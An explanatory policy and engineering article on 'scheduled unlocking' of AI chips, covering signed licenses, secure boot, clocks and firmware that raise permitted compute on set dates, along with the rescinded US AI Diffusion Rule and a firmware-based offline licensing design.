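# Scheduled unlocking of AI chips: licenses, keys and firmware that expand permitted compute on set dates

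## What a scheduled unlock is and what a chip needs to carry one out

A scheduled unlock is an increase in permitted compute that takes effect on a date fixed in advance. Permitted compute is the amount of calculation that a chip, an owner or a country may perform, which may be less than the hardware could do. AI chips are processors built for training and running AI models in data centers, such as Nvidia's H100. No known AI chip works on such a schedule. Most proposals to govern AI chips through their hardware would instead make a chip stop unless someone keeps approving it.

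Scheduled unlocking addresses the risk that a government won't keep a promise to lift limits on AI chips. Suppose a government lets a foreign company buy chips on condition that they run below full capacity, and promises to raise the limit to 25% of capacity in year one, 50% in year two, 75% in year three and 100% in year four. The company accepts the limit at once, pays for the chips and builds data centers around them. The government has to raise the limit later, when it already has most of what it wanted. By then it may gain by waiting, since each month of delay keeps a competitor behind, and a new administration may never have liked the deal. A buyer who foresees this will discount the promise or refuse the limit. So even a government that fully intends to keep its word has a reason to bind itself to the schedule.

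Delay hurts the buyer because AI chips become outdated quickly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) assumes a life of about three years per chip, or a new generation every two years. Over three years, the schedule above gives the buyer 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.5 years of full-capacity work. If every step comes one year late, the total falls by a third, to 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.0. The final step to 100% would come when many owners were already replacing the hardware.

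*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends a related kind of promise. The US Department of Commerce would make commitments about future export access to chip firms that build in certain security features. For example, it could commit to drop its presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China, or not to extend export controls to new countries. CNAS models the idea on the binding contracts that governments have used to guarantee a market for new vaccines. The department would make these commitments to American chip firms, though, and the foreign buyer would have to trust that they held. A scheduled unlock would build part of the promise into the chip that the buyer already owns.

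### Why governments look to chips

Unlike data and algorithms, which are easy to copy, chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship and power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the usual argument for controlling AI through compute. The most capable models need enormous amounts of it, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, and their operations can be counted. A single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Controls could also be limited to a small share of chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

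*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists more efficient algorithms and training spread across distant sites among the main threats to any control based on compute. Better algorithms matter particularly for a schedule, because a chip held at 25% does more useful work each year as the software improves. The percentages therefore understate how fast the owner's real capability grows.

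Export controls apply at the point of sale. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) points out that officials have no reliable way to learn who holds a chip once it has left the country. This has led to interest in hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in a chip, its firmware or its casing that report on or limit how the chip is used. Consumer products already contain such features; an iPhone uses one to block unauthorized applications.

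Offline licensing is the mechanism closest to a scheduled unlock. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, asked for hardware-based ways to limit the training of large AI models, and suggested that chips with such features might be exempt from the controls. In January 2024 the CNAS report already mentioned, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposed "operating licenses" that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. The term "offline licensing" comes from *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, published the same month by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organization. In the RAND scheme, as Ansari reports it, a chip falls to 1% of its performance when its license expires. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) credits both groups with the idea and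 works out a minimal version.

A chip license here is a small, digitally signed file that lets a particular chip do a stated amount of work. It is different from an export license, which is a government's permission to sell abroad.

None of this is ready for hostile conditions. Ansari rates both on-chip metering of compute and hardware off-switches as still needing research and development, and cites the CNAS estimate that the engineering would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to include the result. Expert estimates vary even more for hardware that rival states could use to check on each other. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

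### Signatures, root keys and firmware

A chip that enforces a license needs some way to tell a real license from a forgery. Digital signatures do this with a pair of matching keys. The holder of the private key keeps it secret and uses it to sign the license, and the chip checks the signature with the public key, which anyone may read.

In a toy example, a license reads "chip 118 may run at 50% of capacity", and a standard formula turns this text into a short number called a digest, in this case 4. The authorizer (whoever holds the private key that signs chip licenses) has the private key 7. It raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The chip stores the public key, the numbers 3 and 33. It raises 16 to the third power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. This matches the digest the chip computed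 itself from the text, so the license is genuine. If the owner changes "50%" to "100%", the digest changes and the signature 16 no longer matches. To make a new signature, the owner would need the private key. Anybody could work it out from numbers this small, but real keys are long enough to make the search hopeless.

A signature stays valid no matter who delivers it or how late, so an authorizer can sign a license today that is meant for year four and then disappear. But a signature does not conceal the license, so an owner who holds the year-four license can present it to the chip in year one. Something other than the signature has to enforce the date.

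The signature check protects the chip only if the public key it uses can be trusted. In OpenTitan, an open design for a security chip, each piece of software arrives with a public key attached. The *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* documentation describes how an attacker could sign a forgery with his own key and attach the matching public key. The chip therefore relies on authorized keys stored in memory that can be written only once. Chipmakers often build such memory from fuses, tiny elements in the silicon that a current permanently alters.

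The root key is the manufacturer's signing key, and all other trust in the chip derives from it. The manufacturer keeps the private half, and the chip stores the public half or a fingerprint of it. In Caliptra, an open security design from the CHIPS Alliance, fuses store a 384-bit fingerprint of the manufacturer's public keys.

The root key mainly protects firmware. NIST, the US standards agency, describes firmware as software that provides low-level control of a device's hardware and stays in memory when the power goes off. The manufacturer can replace it with a signed update. Secure boot is a check at start-up that rejects firmware without a trusted signature. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data center hardware, requires the check to begin in code that nobody can alter, which authenticates the next piece of software before handing control to it.

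Secure boot alone doesn't stop an owner from reinstalling old firmware to avoid a new restriction, because the old firmware's signature is still valid. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that can only increase. Once the counter reaches 6, the chip rejects version 5. The CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* uses fuses for the counter. It also provides a fuse that disables the protection, meant only for development and manufacturing devices. Petrie concludes from Nvidia's product documentation that the H100 already has secure boot and rollback protection.

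Together these parts give the manufacturer more control over the schedule than the authorizer has. In Petrie's design, the firmware contains the regulator's public key, and the manufacturer's signature protects the firmware. The manufacturer could therefore sign a new version with a different regulator's key, a slower schedule or no schedule at all. Secure boot would accept the new version because it checks only who signed the code. Rollback protection would then prevent the chip from returning to the version with the original dates.

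Under the architecture in *Secure, Governable Chips*, an owner could not decline the update and keep using the chip, because the security module blocks any chip whose firmware is out of date. CNAS has a sound reason for this, which is to force owners to install security fixes. But the same feature could also force a buyer to install an update that removes the unlock schedule they depend on.

### Renewal and scheduled unlock

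If nobody acts, a scheduled unlock expands the chip's permitted compute, whereas a renewal design stops the chip. Both designs can use signatures, secure boot, meters and counters. The table applies both to the four-year example, assuming the authorizer does nothing after the end of year one.

| Year | Promised capacity | Renewal design | Scheduled unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
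| 2 | 50% | stopped | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | stopped | 75% |
| 4 | 100% | stopped | 100% |

An authorizer may fall silent without hostile intent because it has gone bankrupt, lost its key, or been cut off by a network failure or a war. Under renewal, the owner bears the consequences of all these accidents. Renewal also makes it easy for an authorizer to break a promise, because it can delay without ever announcing a refusal.

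In exchange, the restricting side gives up the protections that license renewal provides. Petrie lists what renewal offers a regulator: stolen chips soon stop working, smuggled chips need a false application for every new license, and the regulator can withhold licenses across the board if an AI system proves to have very dangerous capabilities. A scheduled unlock offers none of these protections. A smuggled chip would unlock on the same dates as a legal one, and a danger discovered in year two would not stop the year-three unlock. A government that expects to need to halt unlocks in an emergency will not want a pure scheduled unlock, and it is hard to see how one could add that ability without restoring the power to delay.

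Petrie warns against stockpiling, in which an owner saves up licenses to keep a chip running after approvals stop. O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting a clock in the chip so that each license can expire. Scheduled unlocking with licenses handed over in advance creates such a stockpile on purpose, so each license needs a start date before which it does not work. An owner waiting for an unlock would want the clock to run fast, not slow, as an owner facing an expiry date would.

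The incentive to break into the chip also falls as the schedule advances, whereas under a permanent licensing scheme a successful attack stays valuable for as long as the chip does. In the four-year example, an owner who defeats the limit gains the missing 75% of capacity in year one, 25% in year three and nothing in year four. The incentive is therefore strongest at the start, when the defenses are newest and least tested. CNAS notes in its December 2024 paper that Nvidia does not intend the security features of the H100's generation to stop sophisticated physical attacks.

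### Tying an unlock to a date

One way to fix the unlock dates is to sign dated licenses in advance. On the day of sale, the authorizer signs three licenses for each chip, which take effect at the start of years two, three and four, and gives them all to the owner. Copying a license does no harm because each one is valid for only one chip. The authorizer could then destroy its private key so that nobody could use it to sign an earlier date or a lower limit. If several parties had to sign, they would do so once, at the start, while they still agreed.

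A date rule in the firmware needs no licenses. The code contains the four percentages and their dates, and the chip applies whichever percentage is current. This is simpler to build, but only the manufacturer's signature backs the promised schedule, and the owner has no separate document from the authorizer to point to.

Both methods need a secure clock, meaning one that sits inside protected hardware and that the owner cannot freely reset. Counting the chip's own clock cycles, as Petrie does to measure usage, does not work because the count stops when the chip is switched off. According to O'Gara and colleagues, a secure clock has to keep accurate time through changes in temperature and pressure, and withstand interference with its power supply. For protections that must never lapse, they suggest a battery inside the enclosure that lasts through shipping and storage. A chip could instead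 get a signed timestamp from an outside server, but whoever runs the server could then postpone the unlock by not answering, as in a renewal scheme.

Clocks can also fail, so the designer has to decide in advance what the chip does when that happens. If it stays at its current step, an honest owner with a flat battery may be stuck at 25%, but if it unlocks, every owner has a reason to disable the clock. Fuses partly solve this, because the chip can burn one at each step so that a later clock failure cannot push it back below a level it has already reached. Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits, which would cover the three that the four-year schedule needs but limit the number of renewals in a design that burns one for every license.

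The remaining method is the timed release of a key. The chip unlocks each step only when it receives a secret number, which is encrypted so that it can't be read until the chosen time. Either recovering the number takes a very long computation, or an outside service publishes what is needed to decrypt it on a set date. The chip needs no clock of its own, because receiving the right number shows that the date has come. It still needs firmware that accepts the number, and the manufacturer can replace that firmware at any time before the number arrives.

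## The AI Diffusion Rule: dated compute allowances in US law, withdrawn before they applied

The US government has come closest to scheduled unlocking with an export regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department published it on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule capped the AI chips that most countries could import, and for approved companies the cap rose on set dates until 2027. The schedule depended entirely on the bureau, because nothing in the chips enforced the limits. The bureau abandoned it four months later, two days before exporters had to comply.

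### The allowances

The rule measured chips by total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Multiplying by length makes speeds on numbers of different lengths comparable, since a chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets the same TPP either way. Officials would measure a country's or company's holdings by adding up the TPP of its chips.

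The United States and 18 allies could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo remained under a presumption of denial. Every other country had the same total ceiling of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with no yearly steps. Under the rule's text, archived by AGORA as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the bureau would presume to approve license applications up to the ceiling and then apply "a policy of denial". A government that gave the US security assurances could have its ceiling raised by up to 100%. A single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license.

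The dated steps applied to companies. A data center operator from almost any country outside the embargoed group could apply to become a "national validated end user", a status that required passing checks on its security, ownership and foreign ties. In each country where the bureau approved it, the company had its own ceiling, separate from the country's.

| Period | Ceiling per company and country (TPP) | Approximate number of H100s |
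|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
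| 2027, all year | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security based these ceilings on a forecast of how large a cluster of chips developers would need to train the most advanced models, and set them about 12 months behind it. The bureau wanted to give industry a predictable three-year roadmap, but it named no figures for later years, citing changes in national security, geopolitics and the AI industry. Companies from the allied countries could instead, with the bureau's approval, build data centers across most of the world, as long as they kept no more than 25% of their total AI computing power outside the allied group and no more than 7% in any one country outside it.

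Under the rule, an operator needed the bureau's approval to use the company schedule. It could lose that approval if it broke the conditions or if either government ended the arrangement between the two countries.

A rising ceiling of this kind lets a buyer purchase more chips, whereas a scheduled unlock releases capacity in chips the buyer already has. To build the company table into hardware, an operator would have to buy all 320,000 H100s at the start, paying eight times as much upfront, and run them at 12.5% of capacity, the equivalent of 40,000. In return, the government could no longer stop the later increases by blocking chip exports.

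### How the schedule ended

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it, and until January 2026 for some security requirements. The bureau said the delay would give companies time to study the rule and comment on it. The delay also gave the incoming Trump administration almost four months to cancel the rule before anyone had to follow it. In April, seven Republican senators urged the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to withdraw it, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The senators argued that the rule burdened American companies and would push other countries toward cheap Chinese substitutes.

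On May 13, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was rescinding the rule. It said in this press release that the requirements would have stifled American innovation, given companies new paperwork, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs the bureau, had told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. The bureau said a formal rescission and a replacement would follow.

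Kessler's instruction ended the schedule in practice, without a vote in Congress or a new regulation from the bureau. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the rule's legal status in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked for the decision, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, which would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the process was finished. In one version of its press release the department "announced" a rescission, and in another it "initiated" one. GAO concluded that the rule was still legally in effect, although Commerce was acting as if it were gone. It also concluded that the blanket decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department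 had to submit to Congress.

The decision did not bring the allowances back. In *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) still described a policy of non-enforcement and expected formal rescission by the end of September. On August 26, 2026, the regulations as republished by CustomsMobile still contained instructions for exporters on calculating TPP for countries with an allocation.

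The withdrawal probably left many of the countries with a ceiling better off, so it is weaker evidence of a broken promise than it may seem. Those countries had needed no license for these chips before 2025, and the withdrawal removed the ceiling along with the schedule. The case does show how easily a three-year roadmap could be undone. An agency can lift a restriction by declining to enforce it, but it can't block a promised increase that way. To stop the 2026 increases, the bureau would have had to publish a table with lower limits, revoke companies' approvals or delay their applications.

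The bureau could easily have published a table with lower allowances, because the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind these controls, exempts it from the usual duties to propose a rule, take comments and wait before the rule takes effect. The act also calls for rules that are predictable and flexible enough to adapt, and the bureau quoted both requirements when it published the AI Diffusion Rule. A buyer planning a data center around the allocation for late 2026 needed the bureau to put predictability first, but had no way to make it do so. Nvidia and other chipmakers had no formal say over the dates either, whereas with a schedule in firmware, the manufacturer can use its signing key to change any part of the schedule.

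### What replaced it

No general replacement had appeared by the summer of 2026. The bureau sent a rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Its stated plan had been to rescind parts of the AI Diffusion Rule and replace them with a "more streamlined framework". Meanwhile, the older controls continued and the bureau changed them piece by piece, for example by giving the United Arab Emirates more favorable treatment in July 2026.

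The change most relevant to scheduled unlocking came on January 15, 2026, exactly a year after the AI Diffusion Rule. In a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) and effective that day, the bureau replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must certify, among other things, that the sale will not make American customers wait longer for chips, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment.

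It limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States, so the ceiling rises as US shipments grow. If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to American customers, China can receive up to 500,000, and at 1.2 million the ceiling becomes 600,000. The bureau doesn't have to approve the new number, although officials can still refuse any individual license. The rule contains no dates and guarantees no increase.

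### Fixed amounts in a growing market

The AI Diffusion Rule allocated fixed amounts of compute, while the H200 ceiling is relative to somebody else's purchases. The difference matters a great deal because the market is growing fast. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, it would grow about 15.6-fold in three years (2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5).

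The next table assumes that the world's stock of AI compute grows at the same rate from 2025 to 2028. It compares the two kinds of allocation with an owner who buys no more chips and whose existing chips follow the four-year schedule from 25% to 100%. Each starts at 1, and the percentages show its share of world compute relative to its 2025 share. The bureau set no allocations for 2028, so the last row uses the 2027 allocations.

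| Start of year | World compute | Country allocation | Company allocation | Four-step chip unlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1 | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) |
| 2026 | 2.5 | 1 (40%) | 3 (120%) | 2 (80%) |
| 2027 | 6.25 | 1 (16%) | 8 (128%) | 3 (48%) |
| 2028 | 15.6 | 1 (6%) | 8 (51%) | 4 (26%) |

The company allocation grew slightly faster than the market for two years, then stayed flat through 2027. By the end of that year, the company's share would have been about half its starting level. By the bureau's measure, a ceiling 12 months behind the frontier in the first quarter of 2027 would have been 21 months behind by the last quarter. The country allocation would have fallen much further behind the market because it never rose.

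The chip unlock has the same problem, and it is harder to fix. The owner's permitted compute quadruples as promised, while its share of the world's compute falls by almost three quarters. Steeper steps would not help much. To keep a constant share and reach 100% in year four, the chip would have to start at only 6.4% of capacity, then rise to 16% and 40%. No buyer would prefer that schedule, because it provides 0.62 years of full-capacity work over the first three years, against 1.5 under the original. A chip can't go beyond 100%, so an owner who wants to keep up has to buy more chips, and the chips already in its data center can't guarantee future sales.

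A relative allowance would keep pace with the market, but someone has to supply the figure it depends on. Under the H200 rule, the exporter reports how many units it has shipped in the United States. That ceiling is also tied to one product, so it will stop rising once American customers move on to newer chips. A chip whose limit followed the size of the world market would need a signed report of the market's size every year, and the signer could delay the unlock by sending the report late. Fixed steps fall behind in a growing market, but they need no further input from anyone.

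### When the unlock comes too late

An individual chip also loses value before it is fully unlocked. Petrie and Onni Aarne report an estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for developing the most advanced models 2.7 to 3.9 years after its launch. Under the four-step schedule, the owner gets full capacity three years after purchase. If the owner bought the chip at launch and it stays useful for 2.7 years, the last step comes after the chip has stopped being useful for that work. If it stays useful for 3.9 years, the owner can use it for that work at full capacity for less than 11 months.

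Over the shorter life, the schedule allows 0.25 + 0.5 + (0.7 × 0.75), or about 1.3 years of full-capacity frontier work out of a possible 2.7, which is 47%. Over the longer life, it allows 2.4 years out of 3.9, or 62%. But buyers often get a chip well after its launch. For a chip bought a year after launch, the shares fall to 35% and 49%, and under both estimates its frontier life ends before the step to 100%.

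Old chips keep some value because they can still run finished models or train smaller ones, and people will pay for them in a shortage. But the promise of 100% in year four is worth much less than it sounds, so a buyer should bargain hardest over the first two steps. The buyer should also ask for the dates to be counted from the chip's launch, so that a late delivery doesn't push back the unlocks. For the same reason, the restricting government gives up little by conceding the last step, which might make an honest commitment easier to get.

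### How export law counts a locked chip

US export law does not clearly settle whether a chip that ships at 25% of capacity is rated by what it can do on arrival or by what it will be able to do later. The first version of the relevant control list entry, 3A090, dates from October 2022 and appears to have covered chips "programmable to have" a certain rate of data transfer to other chips. Under that wording, a manufacturer could not have escaped the control by shipping a chip at a lower rate that someone could later raise.

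The Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the entry in October 2023 and dropped the transfer rate. In the version it summarized in January 2025, the strictest category covers chips "having" a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The word "programmable" no longer affects which chips this category covers, so a seller could argue that a locked chip has only its locked performance.

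For example, an H100 at full capacity has a TPP of 15,800, more than three times the threshold. Locked at 25%, it would have a TPP of about 3,950 and, with an area of about 814 square millimeters, a density of about 4.9. This would put it in a milder category that requires a license for fewer destinations. A year later the chip would unlock to 50%, reach a TPP of 7,900 and cross back over the threshold inside the buyer's data center, with no new export.

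Given that result, officials would probably not accept the locked rating. The technical notes to the entry also weigh against it, since they require exporters to calculate a chip's speed at its theoretical maximum and use the highest figure the manufacturer advertises. A scheduled unlock makes the seller's case especially weak, because a seller who has promised a date can't argue, as one could with an ordinary lock, that the extra capacity may never become available. The bureau has issued no known guidance on the question.

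The H200 rule has the same ambiguity. The exporter must certify that the chips "operate below" the performance limits, which a locked chip does, but the laboratory must confirm their "technical capabilities and functions", which could well include locked capacity. If a chip with a TPP of 36,000 were locked at the factory to 18,000, a laboratory that only ran speed tests would pass it, because the limit is 21,000. However, the rule covers only products that were already on sale in the United States in January 2026, so a version designed later with a lock for the Chinese market would probably not qualify.

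If the full rating counts, a scheduled unlock remains legal, but the government has to license the chip at the outset as though it were already unlocked. This has an advantage for the buyer, because officials decide about year four on the day of sale and can't refuse later. It is a lot to ask of a government that thinks the full chip is too dangerous to export today and has to trust the lock to hold until the unlock date.

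Export law could also let officials block later unlocks by controlling the software. The controls on AI chips extend to certain software for them, and if the bureau treated an unlocking file or firmware update as controlled software, each later delivery might need its own export license. The seller would then depend on the government for each unlock, as under a renewal scheme. The seller could avoid this by handing over all the dated chip licenses with the hardware, provided the chip's firmware can already read them.

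## Offline licenses delivered by a firmware update

In 2024, Petrie designed firmware that would stop an AI chip from working unless it held a valid license. He wanted the simplest design that a manufacturer could install within a year, on both new chips and those already sold. The chip needs no network connection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the license can arrive on a physical drive.

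Petrie meant the design to let regulators cut chips off, and later proposals use it the same way. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing in a "Compute Pause Button" for halting dangerous training runs worldwide. A scheduled unlock would use the same licenses, but the owner would get several years' worth on the day of sale.

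Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version would take six, but nobody is known to have built or tested either. In April 2026, Ansari rated hardware-enforced licensing as still needing research and development, but was more hopeful about licensing built on security features that chipmakers already sell, as long as it doesn't have to withstand a hostile state.

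### How the chip uses a license

The regulator signs each license, which contains the ID of the chip it is for, a license ID and the number of clock cycles it allows. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces the chip's circuits.

After secure boot, the chip looks in its memory for a license and makes four checks:

1. The chip ID matches its own, so one license can't serve thousands of chips.
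2. The license ID is higher than any the chip has used before.
3. The allowance is a reasonable number. A negative one fails, for example.
4. The signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.

Suppose chip 118 has already used license 6 and receives license 7, for 10¹⁵ cycles. It checks the license, records 7 as the highest ID it has used, and adds 10¹⁵ to its usage meter, which counts down as the chip runs. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for license 8. If it has none, it reports this and stays halted until one arrives. The chip could store several licenses so that it never stops for an approved owner.

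The chip has to record the ID before it starts work. If it waited until the allowance ran out, the owner could cut the power just before that point and use the same license again.

Petrie chose to count cycles because every AI chip can do so and the count closely follows running time. A chip with several clocks could also compare them to detect tampering. An owner would request licenses by sending its chips' IDs to the regulator, by email if necessary. The regulator would sign the licenses, and the chipmaker could distribute them from its existing servers. Petrie would not let chipmakers decide who gets a license, because they have a conflict of interest.

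### What the H100 already has

The table lists the hardware features that Petrie's design uses, with his rating of their importance and the evidence that the H100 has them.

| Feature | Purpose | Importance | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot and rollback protection | Keeps out modified or older firmware | High | Documented |
| Permanent memory the owner can't easily alter | Holds the chip's ID and records used licenses | High | Implied by rollback protection; spare room unknown |
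| Attestation | Proves to the regulator which firmware the chip runs and which licenses it has used | Medium | Documented for firmware |
| Several usage meters | Makes tampering with one of them detectable | Medium | Has counters, but not built to resist tampering |
| Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing | Reveals or defeats physical attacks | Medium | No protection against sophisticated attacks |

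In attestation, a chip signs a report about itself that an outsider can check. The evidence for the first three rows comes mainly from Nvidia's product brief for the H100 NVL (2024), which describes a separate security chip that authenticates the firmware before the main chip can start. The security chip also provides rollback protection, remote attestation and key revocation, the ability to retire a signing key. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the H100's generation of chips and the one after it run only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

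A meter could adapt the H100's existing counters for operations and memory accesses, but these were designed for debugging. Ansari considers adapted counters the weakest form of metering against a determined opponent, because firmware interfaces give access to them. O'Gara and colleagues add that users can reset such counters, which a secure meter would have to prevent.

Older chips may lack some of these features. During a shortage of the security chip, Nvidia offered versions without it of several cards from Ampere, the generation before the H100. According to Nvidia's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, these cards kept secure boot and rollback protection but lost firmware attestation and key revocation. They could run a licensing scheme, but a regulator could not check remotely that their owners had installed the new firmware.

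If a chip has no suitable permanent memory, Petrie suggests that it generate a request containing a nonce each time it starts, and that the regulator sign the request and return it. This can't work with a scheduled unlock, because nobody can sign a reply years before the chip has generated the request. The regulator would have to stay available for as long as the chip was in use.

### Recording licenses with fuses

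Petrie thinks spare fuse bits would be the safest record of used licenses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. Fuses on H100-generation chips can be burned after manufacture. Nvidia does this on some of these chips to permanently retire faulty memory channels, although the change can make a chip fail attestation.

Recording licenses uses up fuses quickly because the chip can't reset a fuse once it is burned. In ordinary binary, counting from 1 to 2 changes 01 to 10, which would require resetting a burned fuse. The chip must instead burn a new fuse for each license, like making tally marks.

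Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about 6.8 days at 1.7 GHz (1.7 billion cycles per second). A chip running continuously would need about 54 licenses a year, or about 215 over four years. The CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra design has 128 fuse bits for its firmware version counter. If an H100 had that many to spare and used one per license, they would last about 2.4 years.

Larger licenses solve this problem. A schedule with one license every three months needs only 16 over four years, which fits even Petrie's low guess. A chip running at 1.7 GHz completes about 13.4 × 10¹⁵ cycles in three months, so each license would allow a quarter of that in year one, half in year two, and so on.

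But a restart also wastes more when licenses are larger. In Petrie's design, a chip that loses power loses whatever remains of its current license. Under renewal, that is at most a week's work, and the regulator can issue another license. An owner with sixteen licenses issued in advance gets no replacement, and a crash on the first day of a year-four license would waste almost all of that quarter's compute. Firmware updates also require a restart, so the owner would have to time them for when a license runs out.

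If the chip had 128 spare bits, the authorizer could instead issue eight times as many licenses, each an eighth of the size. The owner would then lose at most about 11 days per restart. Another remedy, suggested by O'Gara and colleagues, is to save the meter reading to flash memory about once an hour and again when the power fails. That would almost eliminate the loss, but ordinary flash memory is easy to rewrite, so the owner could restore an old reading unless the chip protected that memory too.

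### Order without dates

The most serious problem is that rising license IDs control the order in which an owner uses licenses but not when, because Petrie's licenses contain no date. Each license limits the total amount of work but not the speed, so a chip running at full speed uses up a year-one license, meant for a 91-day quarter, in 23 days. An owner who holds all sixteen licenses can then start the next one immediately.

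| Licenses | Intended period | Full-speed days per license | Total work (chip-years) | Used up at full speed by end of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Year 1 | 23 | 0.25 | Month 3 |
| 5–8 | Year 2 | 46 | 0.50 | Month 9 |
| 9–12 | Year 3 | 68 | 0.75 | Month 18 |
| 13–16 | Year 4 | 91 | 1.00 | Month 30 |

The sixteen licenses permit 2.5 chip-years of work, the amount one chip does running at full speed for two and a half years. The owner could use all of it in the first 30 months. The chip would then do four times as much work in year one as planned and none in the last 18 months, but many owners would accept that. If a chip bought at launch is useful for frontier work for only 2.7 years, the schedule allows about 1.3 chip-years of that work, while using the licenses early allows 2.5.

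The final license creates a bigger problem. The chip is supposed to be free of limits after year four, so the owner needs a seventeenth license with an enormous allowance. Petrie's second check requires only that a license ID be higher than the last one used, so the owner could skip the first sixteen licenses and load the seventeenth on the day of delivery.

Even if a stricter rule required each ID to be exactly one higher than the last, an owner could reach the unlimited license the same day by restarting the chip sixteen times, because each restart discards the current license and makes the chip look for another. Petrie's renewal scheme avoids this problem because the regulator never issues an unlimited license, and an owner who discards a license only loses work.

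### Ways to enforce the dates

One fix is to add a start date to each license and a secure clock to the chip. Cinema projectors already enforce dates this way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that licenses could also carry an expiration date, but in a scheduled unlock this would only penalize an owner whose data center opened late.

If licenses have start dates, the schedule depends on the clock instead of the authorizer. But this loses much of the appeal of Petrie's design, because a firmware update can add a date check to chips already sold but can't add a protected clock with its own battery.

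The authorizer could instead keep the licenses and hand over each one on its date. This works with Petrie's firmware unchanged, but the authorizer can delay the unlock by doing nothing, as under renewal. If the chipmaker distributed the licenses, as Petrie suggests, the chipmaker could also delay it.

An outside custodian could hold the signed licenses but could not alter or forge them. If several custodians each held a full set, the owner would need only one of them to deliver, but any one of them could also release the licenses early. Suppose there are three custodians, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing to deliver and a 5% chance of releasing early. The chance that all three refuse is about 0.01%, while the chance that at least one releases early is about 14%. Adding custodians therefore protects the owner from delay but increases the restricting government's risk of early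 release.

The licenses could instead use timed-release encryption. The owner would receive them all on the day of sale, decrypt each one on any computer when its date came, and give the chip an ordinary license. This too works with Petrie's firmware, but the dates would depend on whatever delays decryption, either a long computation or an outside service. Whoever encrypted the licenses could also keep readable copies and leak them.

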